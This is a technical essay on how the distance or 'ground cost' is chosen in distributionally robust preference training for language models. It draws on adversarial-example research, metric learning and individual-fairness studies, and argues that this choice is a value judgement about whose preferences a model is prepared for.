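In a Wasserstein set of infinite order, each record has its own limit on how far it may move, so the adversary can pick the worst position for each one separately, as in the formula above. *Better Safe Than Sorry* (2021) states this equality as a lemma and credits it to earlier work by Staib and Jegelka and by Zhu and colleagues.

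Kim and Kwon (2026), in *Statistical Inference for Adversarial Training*, write out the ground cost, which is zero for a move within the ball and infinite for a longer one. It is also infinite for changing the label, so the adversary can't alter how common each label is. *Adversarial flows* (2024) reaches the same equivalence with a distance that rules out changing labels.

The experience with images therefore applies most directly to methods that perturb text while keeping the label, such as WDPO as implemented and the prompt part of TPO. It applies less to KLDPO, since sets based on f-divergences don't seem to have a strong theoretical connection with adversarial training, according to *Adversarial Classification via Distributional Robustness with Wasserstein Ambiguity* (2020).

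### How a toy problem set the rules

Gilmer, Adams and colleagues (2018), in *Motivating the Rules of the Game for Adversarial Example Research*, trace the ℓp ball to a 2014 paper by Ian Goodfellow, Jonathon Shlens and Christian Szegedy. Goodfellow and his colleagues wanted a toy problem that would be easy to evaluate, and hoped its solutions would carry over to other problems. An image very close to a labelled one should have the same label, so researchers could test a classifier on new images without asking anyone to label them.

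The choice of norm was weakly justified. Goodfellow and colleagues chose ℓ∞ because digital cameras and similar devices don't register changes below a certain size. *A Boundary Tilting Persepective on the Phenomenon of Adversarial Examples* (2016) called this "a reasonable but arbitrary choice" and added that the number of changed pixels also matters for human observers.

By 2018, more than fifty papers were using these rules, and many cited security as the reason. Gilmer, Goodfellow and colleagues looked for a real system whose attackers would need to make a change nobody could notice, and found none. Someone illegally streaming a pay-per-view boxing match can crop the picture as long as viewers can still enjoy the fight. A spammer writes a message from scratch and has no original to stay close to. An attacker who wants a self-driving car to miss a stop sign can knock the sign over.

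Gilmer and colleagues also attacked the strongest defence then available for MNIST, a standard collection of handwritten digits. They changed only background pixels, leaving the digit plainly readable, and the classifier's accuracy fell to 0%. Allowing a larger distance would not have solved the problem, because a distance large enough to include these images would also include images of other digits.

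They advised describing a realistic attacker first and deriving the permitted changes from that description. For preference training, this would mean describing the people who might use a model and how their wishes could differ from the annotators', and then choosing a distance.

### What people see inside the ball

Sharif, Bauer and Reiter (2018), in *On the Suitability of Lp-norms for Creating and Preventing Adversarial Examples*, tested whether small ℓp changes leave a picture looking the same. They asked 399 people to identify the contents of 25 small images each. One group saw unaltered images, another saw images altered to fool only a classifier, and a third saw images altered by a similar amount to fool people as well.

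The table shows how often people gave the original label. The ℓ0 test used handwritten digits, which a member of the team edited by hand for the third group. The other two tests used photographs of animals and vehicles.

| Norm and size of change | Unaltered | Altered to fool a classifier | Altered to fool people too |
|---|---|---|---|
| ℓ0, 4 to 5% of pixels on average | 95% | 97% | 3% |
| ℓ2, distance of 6 | 93% | 89% | 57% |
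| ℓ∞, distance of 0.1 | 91% | 79% | 36% |

Changing fewer than one pixel in twenty turned almost every digit into a different one, and people were about as confident in their answers as before. The ℓ∞ result is less clear, because even the changes meant to fool only the classifier misled some people.

The ℓp ball also leaves out changes that don't matter. Sharif and colleagues give the example of a slightly rotated or shifted photograph, which looks the same to a person but differs from the original in at least 3,010 of its 3,072 pixel values. So closeness in ℓp distance is neither necessary nor sufficient for two pictures to look alike.

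### Why no radius is right

Tramèr, Behrmann and colleagues (2020) show in *Fundamental Tradeoffs between Invariance and Sensitivity to Adversarial Perturbations* why adjusting the radius does not fix this. They call a distance aligned with human judgement if, for any image x, every image that people give the same label as x is closer to x than any image they label differently.

The distance is misaligned at an image of a 3 when some image that people still read as a 3 is further away than the nearest image they read as another digit, which is at a distance ε*. If the training radius is below ε*, training doesn't cover the distant 3, and the classifier may get it wrong. This is excessive sensitivity, the fault that adversarial training is meant to fix. If the radius is above ε*, the classifier is trained to label the other digit a 3. This is excessive invariance, because the classifier ignores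 a change that people see as real.

*Defense Against the Dark Arts* (Goodfellow, 2018) describes an MNIST image of a 3 and one of a 7 that differ in only 63 of their 784 pixels. Faint noise over the whole image changes far more pixels. Because ℓ0 distance counts changed pixels, an ℓ0 ball around the 3 that is large enough to include the noisy version also includes the 7.

Tramèr and colleagues prove that constructing an aligned distance is as hard as building a classifier that always agrees with people, since anyone who had such a distance could label a new image by finding its nearest labelled neighbour. The equivalent for preferences is rather discouraging, because a distance that was right about every change in what people want would already contain most of what preference training is meant to teach.

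### Classifiers that ignore real changes

*Exploiting Excessive Invariance caused by Norm-Bounded Adversarial Robustness* (Jacobsen, Behrmann and colleagues, 2019) gives the extreme example of a classifier that returns the same answer for every input. It is perfectly robust, because no perturbation can change its answer, but useless. A more realistic classifier first turns every pixel black or white. This makes it very robust in ℓ∞ distance, but the conversion can erase a faint mark that turns a 1 into a 4 for a human reader.

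To measure the problem in trained models, Tramèr and colleagues used a computer to alter 100 MNIST digits, moving each towards the closest image of another digit. Forty people then labelled a mix of altered and unaltered images. An alteration succeeded if at least 70% of them agreed on a new digit. The computer's alterations succeeded for 55% of the images with ℓ0 changes and 21% with ℓ∞ changes of up to 0.3. When the ℓ∞ limit was 0.4, they succeeded for 37% of the images, compared with 88% for alterations that one of the researchers made by hand.

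On images altered so that people gave them a new label, classifiers trained for robustness agreed with people less often than an ordinary classifier did. For ℓ∞ changes of up to 0.3, the ordinary classifier matched the new human label 33% of the time, which is also low, and a classifier trained to resist changes of that size never matched it. These figures come from few images, but the pattern held for every robust model tested, including those trained with a radius below 0.1, and agreement fell as the training radius grew. A small radius therefore reduces the harm but does not remove it.

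One of the models had a mathematical proof that it would classify at least 87% of test digits correctly under any ℓ∞ change of up to 0.4. It kept the original label on 96% of the computer-altered images, but agreed with people on only about 60% of them. On the images altered by hand, it agreed with people on 12%. The proof is correct, but it guarantees only that the model's answer stays the same, and for these images the answer should have changed.

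Ordinary test scores don't reveal this because MNIST contains few images that lie between two digits. Tramèr and colleagues note that the number of bright pixels helps to identify an 8 in MNIST, though it would be of little use for handwriting in general. A classifier can rely on such clues and pass every standard test while missing the strokes that define a digit.

### Synonyms and antonyms

Chen, Ji and Evans (2022), in *Balanced Adversarial Training*, found the same trade-off in text. They trained language models to judge whether one sentence follows from another, and made them robust to replacing words with synonyms. The method treated words as synonyms if their embeddings were close enough. They then tested the models by replacing words with synonyms, which should leave the answer unchanged, and with antonyms, which should usually change it.

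The table shows how often each kind of replacement fooled the model RoBERTa.

| Training | Fooled by synonyms | Fooled by antonyms |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 30.9% | 55.9% |
| Robust to synonyms | 10.0% | 67.2% |
| Balanced | 27.5% | 33.0% |

Synonym training cut errors on synonyms by two thirds but raised errors on antonyms by a fifth. The balanced method pulls the model's representations of two sentences together when they differ by a synonym and pushes them apart when they differ by an antonym. It loses most of the improvement on synonyms but makes far fewer errors on antonyms. It needs a dictionary of antonyms, so somebody has to supply a list of changes that matter.

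### Moving away from ageing parents

The image results suggest that if a real change of values counts as small, training will teach the model to ignore it. Whether this is true depends on what the set of small changes allows to vary.

Suppose 90% of people ask only about moving away from their parents, and prefer advice centred on their own wishes (A) to advice that puts duty first (C). The other 10% add that looking after their parents is their duty, and prefer C to A. Ordinary training can serve both groups, because the model can use the extra sentence to tell them apart.

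If the distance treats the two questions as near, the adversary can swap one for the other but must keep the recorded preference. It can present the question about duty with A marked as the better answer, or the plain question with C marked as better. Any difference between the model's responses to the two questions raises the worst-case loss, so the best robust model responds to both the same way. Its confidence in A is 90%, the share of records that prefer A.

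When the set instead allows labels to change, with a budget of 10% as in TPO, the model's predictions become less confident on each question but still distinguish between questions.

| What counts as small | Confidence in A over C, plain question | Confidence in A over C, duty mentioned |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing (ordinary training) | near 100% | near 0% |
| Reversing up to 10% of labels | 90% | 10% |
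| Adding the sentence about duty, labels fixed | 90% | 90% |

So a low ground cost helps the people who want C if the recorded preference may change, as in the earlier examples, but it trains the model to ignore what these people wrote if only the text may change.

People who want a referral to a religious adviser (D) could fare worse still. Suppose some users mention their faith when they ask about their parents, but nobody in the data does. Ordinary preference training has little effect on how the model answers these users, so it may still respond sensibly because of what it learned earlier. Robust training that treats the mention of faith as a small change would extend A to them too. Accuracy on held-out records would not fall, because those records don't contain such users either.

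I doubt that the published versions of WDPO and TPO go this far. Their steps in embedding space are small and cannot add a sentence. The more likely danger is a change to a single word, such as from "secular" to "religious", if the two embeddings are close. Jian and Yang's test of prompt shifts would not detect this, because it replaced words only with synonyms. A companion test could replace the word that expresses what the user wants and check that the model's preference changes too.

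### Distances closer to human judgement

One response to the failures of ℓp norms was to learn a better distance. *Perceptual Adversarial Robustness* (Laidlaw, Singla and Feizi, 2020) used LPIPS, which runs two pictures through a neural network and compares the network's activations. In a study with about 14,000 judgements, people saw two pictures for a second each and said whether they were the same. Across kinds of alteration, the average LPIPS distance correlated at 0.94 with how often people noticed a difference.

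Laidlaw and colleagues then trained classifiers within an LPIPS ball and tested them on five kinds of attack not used in training. Such tests matter because protection against one type of change often doesn't extend to others. *Transfer of Adversarial Robustness Between Perturbation Types* (2019) points out that models hardened against ℓ∞ changes remain vulnerable to small rotations, and argues that any single, simply defined type of change is probably not enough. The next table gives accuracy on photographs from 100 categories. An image counts in the last column only if the classifier withstands all five attacks on it.

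| Training | Unaltered | ℓ∞ attack | ℓ2 attack | Spatial distortion | All five attacks |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 89.1% | 0.0% | 0.0% | 0.0% | 0.0% |
| ℓ∞ ball | 81.7% | 55.7% | 3.7% | 4.6% | 0.5% |
| ℓ2 ball | 75.3% | 46.1% | 41.0% | 22.8% | 12.3% |
| LPIPS ball | 72.6% | 45.0% | 37.7% | 51.3% | 32.5% |

This is good evidence that the choice of distance can matter in practice, which the experiments on preference training have not yet shown. The improvement comes with a 16.5-point drop in accuracy on unaltered images compared with ordinary training. The protection is also incomplete, since the strongest attack within an LPIPS ball still reduced this classifier's accuracy to 2.4%. In this version, the classifier being trained also supplies the distance, so the distance changes during training, as it can in WDPO.

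Any change to text is visible, so researchers usually require that an altered sentence keep its meaning. *Reevaluating Adversarial Examples in Natural Language* (Morris, Lifland and colleagues, 2020) tested whether two well-known attacks that replace words with supposed synonyms meet this requirement. One of them had turned "a riveting and surprisingly romantic ride" into "a baffling and surprisingly sappy motorbike". People rated their agreement that the changes preserved the meaning on a scale from 1 to 5, where 4 means "agree", and the average scores for the two attacks were 3.28 and 2.70. *Elephant in the Room* (2020) also found that many attacks on text produce unnatural language and fail to preserve the original label.

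Morris and colleagues then used human ratings to set stricter limits on how far the embeddings of words and sentences could move, and added a grammar checker. The success rate of one attack fell from 85–95%, depending on the dataset, to 5–15%. Most of the apparent weakness of the language models had come from limits loose enough to allow sentences with a different meaning. A developer who reports robustness to "small" changes in preferences without checking the limit against human ratings could overstate or understate it by a similar margin.

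Recent theory mostly takes the distance as given. *Wasserstein distributional adversarial training for deep neural networks* (2025) trains against attacks limited by a Wasserstein distance between whole distributions, which still requires a ground cost. Kim and Kwon (September 2026) say the most popular choice is a cost that is zero inside a ball and infinite outside it. They prove theorems about how the measured risk of adversarial training varies from sample to sample for a given cost.

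### Whose judgement the distance should match

All these corrections rely on people agreeing about what they see. In the study by Tramèr and colleagues, everyone who labelled the 100 unaltered digits agreed on 98 of them, and more than 90% agreed on the other two. Because of this agreement, the researchers could say that a distance was wrong. But Zhang and colleagues found wide disagreement about values within every country they surveyed, even on everyday prompts.

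If people disagree about which answers belong together, there may be no distance that meets the definition of aligned for all of them. Suppose one person sorts the four answers by whether they put obligations ahead of personal wishes, and so groups the religious adviser (C) with duty to parents (D). An aligned distance must then put C closer to D than to A. Another person sorts the answers by whether they are religious and groups A, B and C together, so C must be closer to A than to D. No distance can satisfy both people, however carefully it is measured.

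## Learning the distance from data or from people

A developer can learn the ground cost from the training data or by asking people which changes in preferences they consider small. Pixel norms and token embeddings are already available, but neither measures how much a change in preferences matters.

### A distance learned from labelled pairs

Most work on robust training uses the data only to place the centre of the robustness set. Blanchet, Kang and colleagues (2017), in *Data-Driven Optimal Transport Cost Selection for Distributionally Robust Optimization*, use the data to shape the set as well. Their ground cost is the square of a Mahalanobis distance, which gives different features different weights:

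d(x, x′)² = (x − x′)ᵀ Λ (x − x′)

If the matrix Λ is diagonal, it simply lists one weight per feature. To find Λ, they start from pairs of records that should be close and pairs that should be far apart, and solve

minimise Σ d² over the similar pairs, subject to Σ d² ≥ 1 over the dissimilar pairs

Suppose that a developer describes each record by two features of the preferred answer, its tone and its substance. If similar pairs often differ in tone but seldom in substance, and dissimilar pairs differ mainly in substance, the solution gives tone a low weight and substance a high one. (As written, the problem can even put all the weight on a single direction, which would make some changes free. A developer would want some weight on everything.)

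With weights of 0.1 for tone and 10 for substance, and a limit of 0.1 on the average squared distance, every record can move by 1 in tone, because 0.1 × 1² = 0.1, but only by 0.1 in substance, because 10 × 0.1² = 0.1. A few records can move further if the rest stay where they are. If the person's own wishes (A) and duty to parents (C) differ by 1 in substance and not at all in tone, the squared distance from A to C is 10, so the limit allows only 1% of people to change from A to C.

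| Weight on tone | Weight on substance | Every record can move in tone by | Every record can move in substance by | C can reach |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 10 | 1 | 0.1 | 2% |
| 1 | 1 | 0.32 | 0.32 | 11% |
| 10 | 0.1 | 0.1 | 1 | 90% |

With equal weights, the set just includes the population in which 11% want C. The learned weights exclude it.

### Why the changes that matter become expensive

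Blanchet and colleagues intend the method to put a high cost on any move that would substantially affect performance, so that the adversary uses its budget on other moves. They also set an infinite cost on changing the label.

For their purpose, which is to predict well on new data from the same source, this makes sense. If substance determines the label, a record with new substance and the old label is simply false. Training on many such records would teach a model to ignore substance, much as robust image classifiers learned to ignore the strokes that turn one digit into another. For linear regression, the weights and budget above add this penalty to the root mean squared error:

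√( β_tone² + 0.01 · β_substance² )

where each β is the model's coefficient for that feature. Relying on tone incurs ten times the penalty of relying on substance, so the model learns to use substance.

The same weights are a poor choice when the worry is that users want different things. The change from A to C is then real, and it is the one training most needs to cover. Counting it as a large change reduces conservatism, but only by leaving the most consequential shifts outside the set. The worst-case loss also falls, which could look like an improvement in robustness even though the people who want C are no better off.

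In their experiments, Blanchet and colleagues built the pairs from near neighbours, treating two records as similar if they had the same label and dissimilar if they had different labels. No person judged any pair, and finding near neighbours already requires a distance measure. A developer who found them with text embeddings would carry some of the faults of embedding distance into the learned distance.

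A more recent approach replaces the pairs with models that already exist. Wang, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Knowledge-Guided Wasserstein Distributionally Robust Optimization*, consider cases such as health records, where the data at hand may be few but earlier models trained on large populations are available. If θ holds the coefficients of an earlier model, they add to the usual ground cost a term

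λ · h( |θᵀ(x − x′)| )

which grows with the change in that model's prediction. A larger λ gives a smaller set. If h squares its input and the earlier model looks only at substance, a λ of 99 gives weights of 1 and 100, the same ratio as in the example.

An infinite λ rules out every change that would alter the earlier model's prediction. For linear regression, training then penalises the new model for departing from a multiple of the old one, and the penalty grows with the radius. In preference training, the earlier model might be an existing reward function that scores A well above C. A larger radius normally makes training more cautious, but here it would make the new model rely more on the old reward function. That helps if the old function predicts the new users' preferences correctly, but a developer worried about a shift in values doesn't know whether it does.

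### Similar people, similar treatment

Fairness researchers had to choose a distance too, and they were more open about the moral judgement involved. Dwork, Hardt and colleagues (2011), in *Fairness Through Awareness*, propose that a system should treat similar people similarly. For any two people x and y, they require

D( M(x), M(y) ) ≤ d(x, y)

where M(x) is the distribution of outcomes that the system gives to x, D compares two such distributions, and d measures how similar the two people are for the task at hand. If D is total variation and two loan applicants are 0.1 apart, their chances of approval can differ by at most ten percentage points.

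Dwork and colleagues show that their condition guarantees similar outcomes for two groups as a whole only if the Wasserstein distance between the groups, with d as the ground distance, is small. So d determines which differences between groups the system may act on.

*Fairness Through Awareness* (2012) assumes that the company running the system can't be trusted to choose d, the distance between people. Instead, a regulator would impose d or a civil rights organisation would propose it, and it would be public and "open to discussion and continual refinement". The company could then pursue its own goals within those limits. The paper describes obtaining such a distance as one of the hardest parts of its proposal. *Fairness Through Computationally-Bounded Awareness* (2018) suggests asking a panel of experts to score a small sample of pairs of people, though no sample can guarantee fair treatment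 for every pair.

*Training individually fair ML models with Sensitive Subspace Robustness* (2019) builds this idea into a Wasserstein set. Its method, SenSR, gives a low ground cost to changes in sensitive attributes, such as a job applicant's gender or ethnicity, and keeps the label fixed. The adversary can change these attributes almost freely, so the model does best by ignoring them.

Suppose that past employers preferred men to equally qualified women. Gender then predicts who got the job, so a distance learned from hiring decisions would count a change of gender as large, and the trained model could go on using gender. SenSR would count the same change as small. We can't tell from the data which distance is right, because the correlation is the same either way, so somebody has to decide that gender should not matter.

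Robust preference training needs a different recipe from both of these, because it has to let the preference itself change.

| Aim | Changes with a low cost | Can the label change? | What the model learns |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy on the same population | Features that don't predict the label | No | To rely on informative features |
| Equal treatment | Sensitive attributes | No | To ignore those attributes |
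| Readiness for other preferences | Changes in what people want | Yes | To allow for people who want something else |

Reusing one application's distance measure in another can do harm. For example, a hiring system should ignore an applicant's religion, but a chatbot should consider religion when a user asks for a religious adviser (D).

### Asking people for distances

Few people could write down a distance between two answers as a formula, but most could say which of two answers is more like a third. Ilvento (2019), in *Metric Learning for Individual Fairness*, builds a method on such comparisons. The method concerns similarity between people, but it works equally well for answers:

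1. Choose one item as a reference point, for example A.
2. Ask a human judge questions of the form "Is A closer to C or to D?" until all the items are in order of their distance from A.
3. Ask for a numerical distance at a few places in this order, and fill in the rest.
4. Estimate the distance between any two items as the difference between their distances from A.

Sorting 1,000 items takes roughly 10,000 comparisons. The judge has to give far fewer numbers, but numbers are harder to produce consistently. If C is 0.5 from A and D is 1 from A, the method puts C and D 0.5 apart, though their true distance could be anything from 0.5 to 1.5. If the judge's numbers are accurate, the triangle inequality ensures that the estimate is never too high.

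In fairness applications, underestimating a distance is safe because it only makes the system treat people more alike. In a robustness set, underestimating distances preserves the intended protection but also adds populations that nobody meant to include. For example, if the judge places both a religious adviser and a string of random letters at a distance of 1 from A, the method estimates the distance between them as zero. Ilvento reduces this problem by using several reference points and keeping the largest estimate for each pair.

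A developer would also need to word the question carefully. "Which answers are most alike?" is about content, whereas a robustness set might call for "Which changes in what people want should the model be ready for?" The same change can count as small under one question and large under the other.

### What happened when researchers asked

In *An Empirical Study on Learning Fairness Metrics for COMPAS Data* (2019), Wang, Grgić-Hlača and colleagues tried to learn a distance between criminal defendants. They recruited 29 Americans who said they had served on a jury, and kept the answers of the 20 who passed their quality checks. Each participant rated how likely 200 defendants were to commit another crime within two years, and said whether each defendant should get bail. The survey took a little over an hour on average.

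The researchers inferred similarity from the ratings, not from direct judgments of similarity, so two defendants with the same rating counted as similar. They fitted distances to 140 defendants and tested them on the other 60. The learned distances were clearly better than ordinary Euclidean distance at predicting which of two defendants had a rating closer to a third's, but only slightly better at predicting the ratings themselves. In a further test on risk scores from COMPAS, a commercial tool that American courts use, the share of wrong comparisons fell by only two to five percentage points with the better setting, which was about as large as the spread between repeated runs.

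Ratings are easy to collect, but very different answers can get the same rating. If someone gives both a neutral survey (B) and a religious adviser three points out of five, this method treats the two answers as similar. People who agree on a rating can also disagree about what to do. One participant would have granted bail to 76.5% of the defendants they considered extremely likely to reoffend, while others would have granted it to none of theirs.

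Lahoti, Gummadi and Weikum (2019), in *Operationalizing Individual Fairness with Pairwise Fair Representations*, doubt that people can supply a numerical distance. They ask only which pairs deserve the same treatment, and link those pairs in a graph. For a dataset of about 2,000 American communities, they collected residents' safety ratings for about 1,500 and linked communities with matching ratings. They trained a representation that places linked communities close together. On new communities, the representation scored 68% on their measure of consistent treatment when trained with all the ratings, and 59% with a tenth of them.

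When groups are hard to compare, Lahoti and colleagues rank people within each group and link those at the same level. They did this for criminal defendants, using rankings from the COMPAS tool rather than from human judges. A developer could adapt the idea to preferences by asking each community to rank the answers separately and linking the favourites. If one community's favourite is A and another's is C, A and C would count as close, however different their content. That suits a set meant to cover a change from one community to the other. But Lahoti and colleagues assume that the judges largely agree, and say their method loses its advantage when they don't.

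In *EARN Fairness* (2025), Luo, Nakao and colleagues let 18 people without a background in AI choose among eight tests of whether a credit-rating system is fair. These tests are usually called metrics, but they are criteria for judging a system, not distances between people. No test was the first choice of more than seven participants. Demographic parity, which requires equal approval rates across groups, is the most widely used in research, but nobody put it first.

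One of the eight criteria, consistency, requires similar applicants to get similar results, so it needs a distance between applicants. Five participants liked being able to compare themselves with similar people, but five worried that the similarity measure could itself be biased. This worry is reasonable and applies equally to a ground cost.

In a follow-up, *I think this is fair* (Luo, Nakao and colleagues, 2026), the researchers let 30 people choose which features of an applicant to check for unfairness, and analysed the choices of 26. Together, these 26 chose 19 of the 20 available features. Fifteen chose whether the applicant had registered a telephone number, which experts seldom consider. Twenty used different criteria for different features, and ten reordered their priorities during the session.

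These studies covered bail, neighbourhoods and credit, so they are only indirect evidence about what people want from a chatbot. They suggest that ordinary people can make such judgements and will raise concerns that a developer might miss. They also cast doubt on the idea that everyone shares a single, stable distance. Ilvento's main results assume that judges agree with one another and don't change their minds while answering.

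### Who judges the judges

Robust training is meant to address the possibility that annotators' preferences might not match those of users. Asking people about distances raises a similar problem, because their judgements of similarity might not match those of users either.

If the developer picks 20 respondents, as many as in the bail study, at random from the population in the original example, the chance that none of them wants C is 0.99²⁰, or about 82%. People who want D are missing altogether, just as they were from the preference data. The developer could recruit these groups deliberately, but only if it knew they existed.

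Even a perfectly representative panel needs a rule for combining its answers. Suppose Ana sets the distance from A to B at 2 and from A to C at 0.5, Ben sets them at 0.5 and 2, and both set the distance from A to D at 1. The table uses a radius of 0.1 and the losses from the original example, and it considers only changes from A.

| Rule | C can reach | B can reach | Worst-case loss |
|---|---|---|---|
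| Ana's costs | 21% | 15% | 0.80 |
| Ben's costs | 6% | 30% | 0.71 |
| Average of the two | 9% | 18% | 0.71 |
| Larger of the two | 6% | 15% | 0.71 |
| Smaller of the two | 21% | 30% | 0.80 |

A population in which 11% want C is inside Ana's set but outside the set built from average costs. Averaging also favours the majority. If 99 people agree with Ben and one agrees with Ana, the average cost of changing A into C is 1.985, and C can reach 6%, about the same as under Ben's cost alone. A developer who adopted robust training to avoid favouring the majority would end up favouring it through the distance.

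A further panel could decide which rule to use, but its members may also disagree, and someone has to choose them. Ilvento acknowledges this difficulty and leaves the selection of judges to philosophy and policy, asking, for example, whether historically disadvantaged groups should choose some of them.

Elicitation is still useful despite the regress. In the table, D can reach 10% under every rule, because Ana and Ben agree about it. A developer could train models with different respondents' costs and see where the models behave differently. If the models give much the same advice on a question, the respondents' disagreement matters little there. If they don't, the developer has at least found a specific case for people to argue about, which is easier than arguing about distances in general.

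### Keeping everyone's set

Instead of merging the costs, a developer could keep a separate set for each respondent and prepare for every population that lies in at least one of them. Training would then solve

minimise over θ: the maximum, over all respondents k, of the worst-case loss in respondent k's set

This has the same form as group robust preference optimisation, with respondents in place of groups. With Ana and Ben, the union covers populations in which C reaches 21% and others in which B reaches 30%, so nobody has to give up any protection to reach a compromise.

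For small disagreements, Ilvento similarly suggests taking the smaller of the judges' distances for each pair. A robustness set built this way can be larger than the union of the judges' sets. If 10% of the population moves from A to C and another 10% from A to B, the total distance is 0.25 for both Ana and Ben, so the resulting population lies outside both their sets. With the smaller distance for each move, the total is 0.1 and the population is inside the new set.

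Using a union makes training more cautious, because each new respondent can add populations but never remove any. With enough respondents, almost every change will seem small to somebody. A single careless answer can also dominate training. If one respondent sets the distance from A to a preference for random letters at 0.5, and the loss on such a record is 50, the worst-case loss rises from 0.80 to 10.2 and training would concentrate on random letters.

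The developer could guard against this by admitting a population only if at least, say, 5% of respondents include it in their sets. But that would also exclude populations that only the 1% who want C consider near. As with high-loss records, a rule based only on numbers can't distinguish a rare mistake from a rare conviction, though a person who reads the respondents' reasons often could.

### Negotiation and separate sets

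Discussion lets people give those reasons. After the individual sessions in *EARN Fairness*, the researchers formed three teams of six, deliberately mixing people with different preferences, and asked each team to agree on a criterion. (One person did not turn up.) The teams went about it differently:

- Team 1 voted, dropped the least popular options and followed the majority. It then split three to three and talked through the reasons.
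- Team 2 insisted on unanimity. Nobody changed their mind after hearing the others, and the team got out of the deadlock by combining criteria.
- Team 3 held a debate in which two members did much of the arguing.

All three teams reached agreement without help from the researchers by combining a group criterion with one or two individual ones. This is encouraging, but fairness tests are easier to combine than ground costs. A bank can run two tests in sequence, whereas a robustness set has to be larger to accommodate two people's costs. The participants also had similar roles, as potential loan applicants, and Luo and colleagues leave open how to extend the process to hundreds or thousands of people. A minority that makes up 1% of the population would have no member on most teams of six and would be outvoted on the rest.

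Ilvento sees disagreement between judges as useful because it draws attention to particular cases that need discussion. Where society has no shared view of similarity, she suggests that a fair procedure may be better than a distance. She also proposes learning a separate distance for each judge, so that judges can be added or replaced later without starting again. A developer could then revise the rule first chosen for merging the distances.

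Each community could also have its own set, built from a ground cost it supplies. The developer would train a separate model for each community or tell a shared model which community the user belongs to. A community that expects many of its members to put duty to parents first could give that change a low ground cost, while another prepared for different changes. Neither would have to accept the other's idea of a small change or lose performance to guard against the changes the other expects.

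The developer would need to know each user's community, which many people would rather not reveal, and people who belong to several would have to choose one. Each model would also have fewer records to learn from. The harder problem is disagreement inside a community. If religious leaders set the cost for their community, they might see a turn towards secular advice as an enormous change and give it a very high cost. The set would then leave out the members most likely to want something different from their neighbours, and those members would need some way to challenge the leaders' choice.

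## Who makes the choice now, and how it could be disputed

Several groups each decide part of what counts as a small change in preferences, usually while working on something else. First, the data team recruits the annotators and picks the model that writes the candidate answers. If that model never suggests a religious adviser (D), no later reweighting can bring in the people who want one. The researchers who pretrained the language model supply the distance between embeddings, a by-product of training the model to predict text. The designers of the training method then choose the form of the robustness set and which parts of a record may change. Finally, engineers choose the radius, or a temperature or penalty that stands in for it.

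Engineers can make many of these choices. Jian and Yang give TPO one radius for the group shares, plus two radii and a penalty for each group, which allows 19 separate settings with the six groups in their tests. Engineers who reuse published code may keep the settings that came with it.

This division of labour makes the choice hard to dispute. Suppose a charity complains that a chatbot never puts duty to parents first (C). Each group involved may have a truthful answer: the engineers used a published method, the researchers who developed it used a standard distance, and the data team collected what the engineers asked for.

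### The reasons that researchers give

Researchers mostly justify their distances by convention or ease of computation. A recent example comes from Wu, Qian and colleagues (2026), in *Distributionally Robust Listwise Preference Optimization*, who train on rankings of several answers instead of pairs. Their adversary may replace the recorded ranking with any other, with a probability of up to ρ, so the robust loss is

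(1 − ρ) · loss on the recorded ranking + ρ · loss on the worst ranking

Ten answers can be ranked in more than 3.6 million ways, but the worst ranking is always the reverse of the model's own order, so a single sort finds it.

| Method | Distance | Stated reason |
|---|---|---|
| KLDPO and WDPO | KL and Wasserstein | "More standard" in alignment than total variation |
| Robust reward learning and DPO | Total variation | None in the main text |
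| DRO-REBEL | KL, chi-squared or Wasserstein | Each has its own "robustness profile" and a tractable dual |
| DPO-PRO | Chi-squared, on labels | An exact solution at almost no extra cost |
| TPO | Wasserstein | A "tractable learning objective" |
| Robust regret | ℓ1, on reward scores | Training can estimate the correction from sampled answers |
| Robust listwise training | Total variation, on rankings | Sorting gives the exact worst case |

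The last column contains nothing about how people's preferences change. *Online Distributionally Robust LLM Alignment via Regression to Relative Reward* comes closest. It suggests that a developer can tailor the distance to the expected shift, but the passage introducing its three distances doesn't indicate which one suits which shift. *Distributionally Robust Reinforcement Learning with Human Feedback*, the source of the second row, treats the design of a distance for text as an open question.

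Computational reasons for choosing a set are legitimate, since a set can't protect anyone if developers can't optimise over it. But those reasons seldom favour only one distance. DPO-PRO would be just as easy to compute with total variation, because the adversary would move each probability by ρ, stopping at 0 or 1. Suppose a developer sets the radius under each distance so that an evenly divided public can shift by 16 percentage points. If 98.9% of people prefer the person's own wishes (A) to C, the share who prefer C can then grow from 1.1% to 4.4% under chi-squared, but to 17% under total variation.

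The sorting trick has a similar side effect. Under total variation, reversing a whole ranking counts as no bigger a change than swapping its last two answers. If the developer instead counted each swap of neighbouring answers, then with three answers, a radius of 0.1 would allow 10% of people to make one swap but only 3.3% to reverse their ranking completely, since a full reversal takes three swaps.

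### Use by laboratories

Two of the six researchers who developed KLDPO and WDPO work at Google DeepMind, and a third works at Tencent. Xu and colleagues tested the methods only on fairly small open models, so their paper is not evidence that either company trains its own chatbots this way. A company that used these methods would not have to announce it, and users could hardly tell from its chatbot's answers.

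The question of who should choose arises even if no company uses these methods, because ordinary DPO has a radius of zero, so it prepares for no change in preferences.

### Why the choice is a value judgement

The next table shows how much can depend on the ground cost. A developer has the ordinary model from the four-answer example and two alternatives, all with invented losses. Only A records may change, either to C or to the neutral survey (B), and the radius is 0.1. In "C is near", the ground cost is 0.5 for changing A to C and 2 for changing A to B. In "B is near", the developer swaps these values. Bold marks the model with the lowest worst-case loss.

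| Model | Loss on A | Loss on B | Loss on C | Worst case if C is near | Worst case if B is near |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 0.1 | 1 | 3 | 0.80 | 0.40 |
| Better for C | 0.2 | 1 | 1.5 | **0.55** | 0.45 |
| Better for B | 0.2 | 0.3 | 3 | 0.80 | **0.38** |

Either way, the 890 people who want A are worse off, because the model's probability for their choice falls from about 90% to 82%. If C is near, the ten people who want C benefit, and theirs rises from 5% to 22%. If B is near, the hundred people who want B benefit instead, and theirs rises from 37% to 74%. The developer uses the same data, radius and candidate models in both cases.

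Robust training guards against the preference shifts in a chosen set, and guarding against one shift usually makes the model worse for somebody else. The preference data contain no information about which shifts matter most, so whoever chooses the set also decides how to distribute the risk of bad answers between people.

If ordinary training has found the model with the lowest average loss on the data, no other model can do better on average for the people in the data, but real training runs often don't find that model. In *Distributionally Robust Reinforcement Learning with Human Feedback*, robust DPO improved accuracy on data from the training source from 60.9% to 64.5% as the radius grew from zero to 1, so the ordinary model evidently had room to improve.

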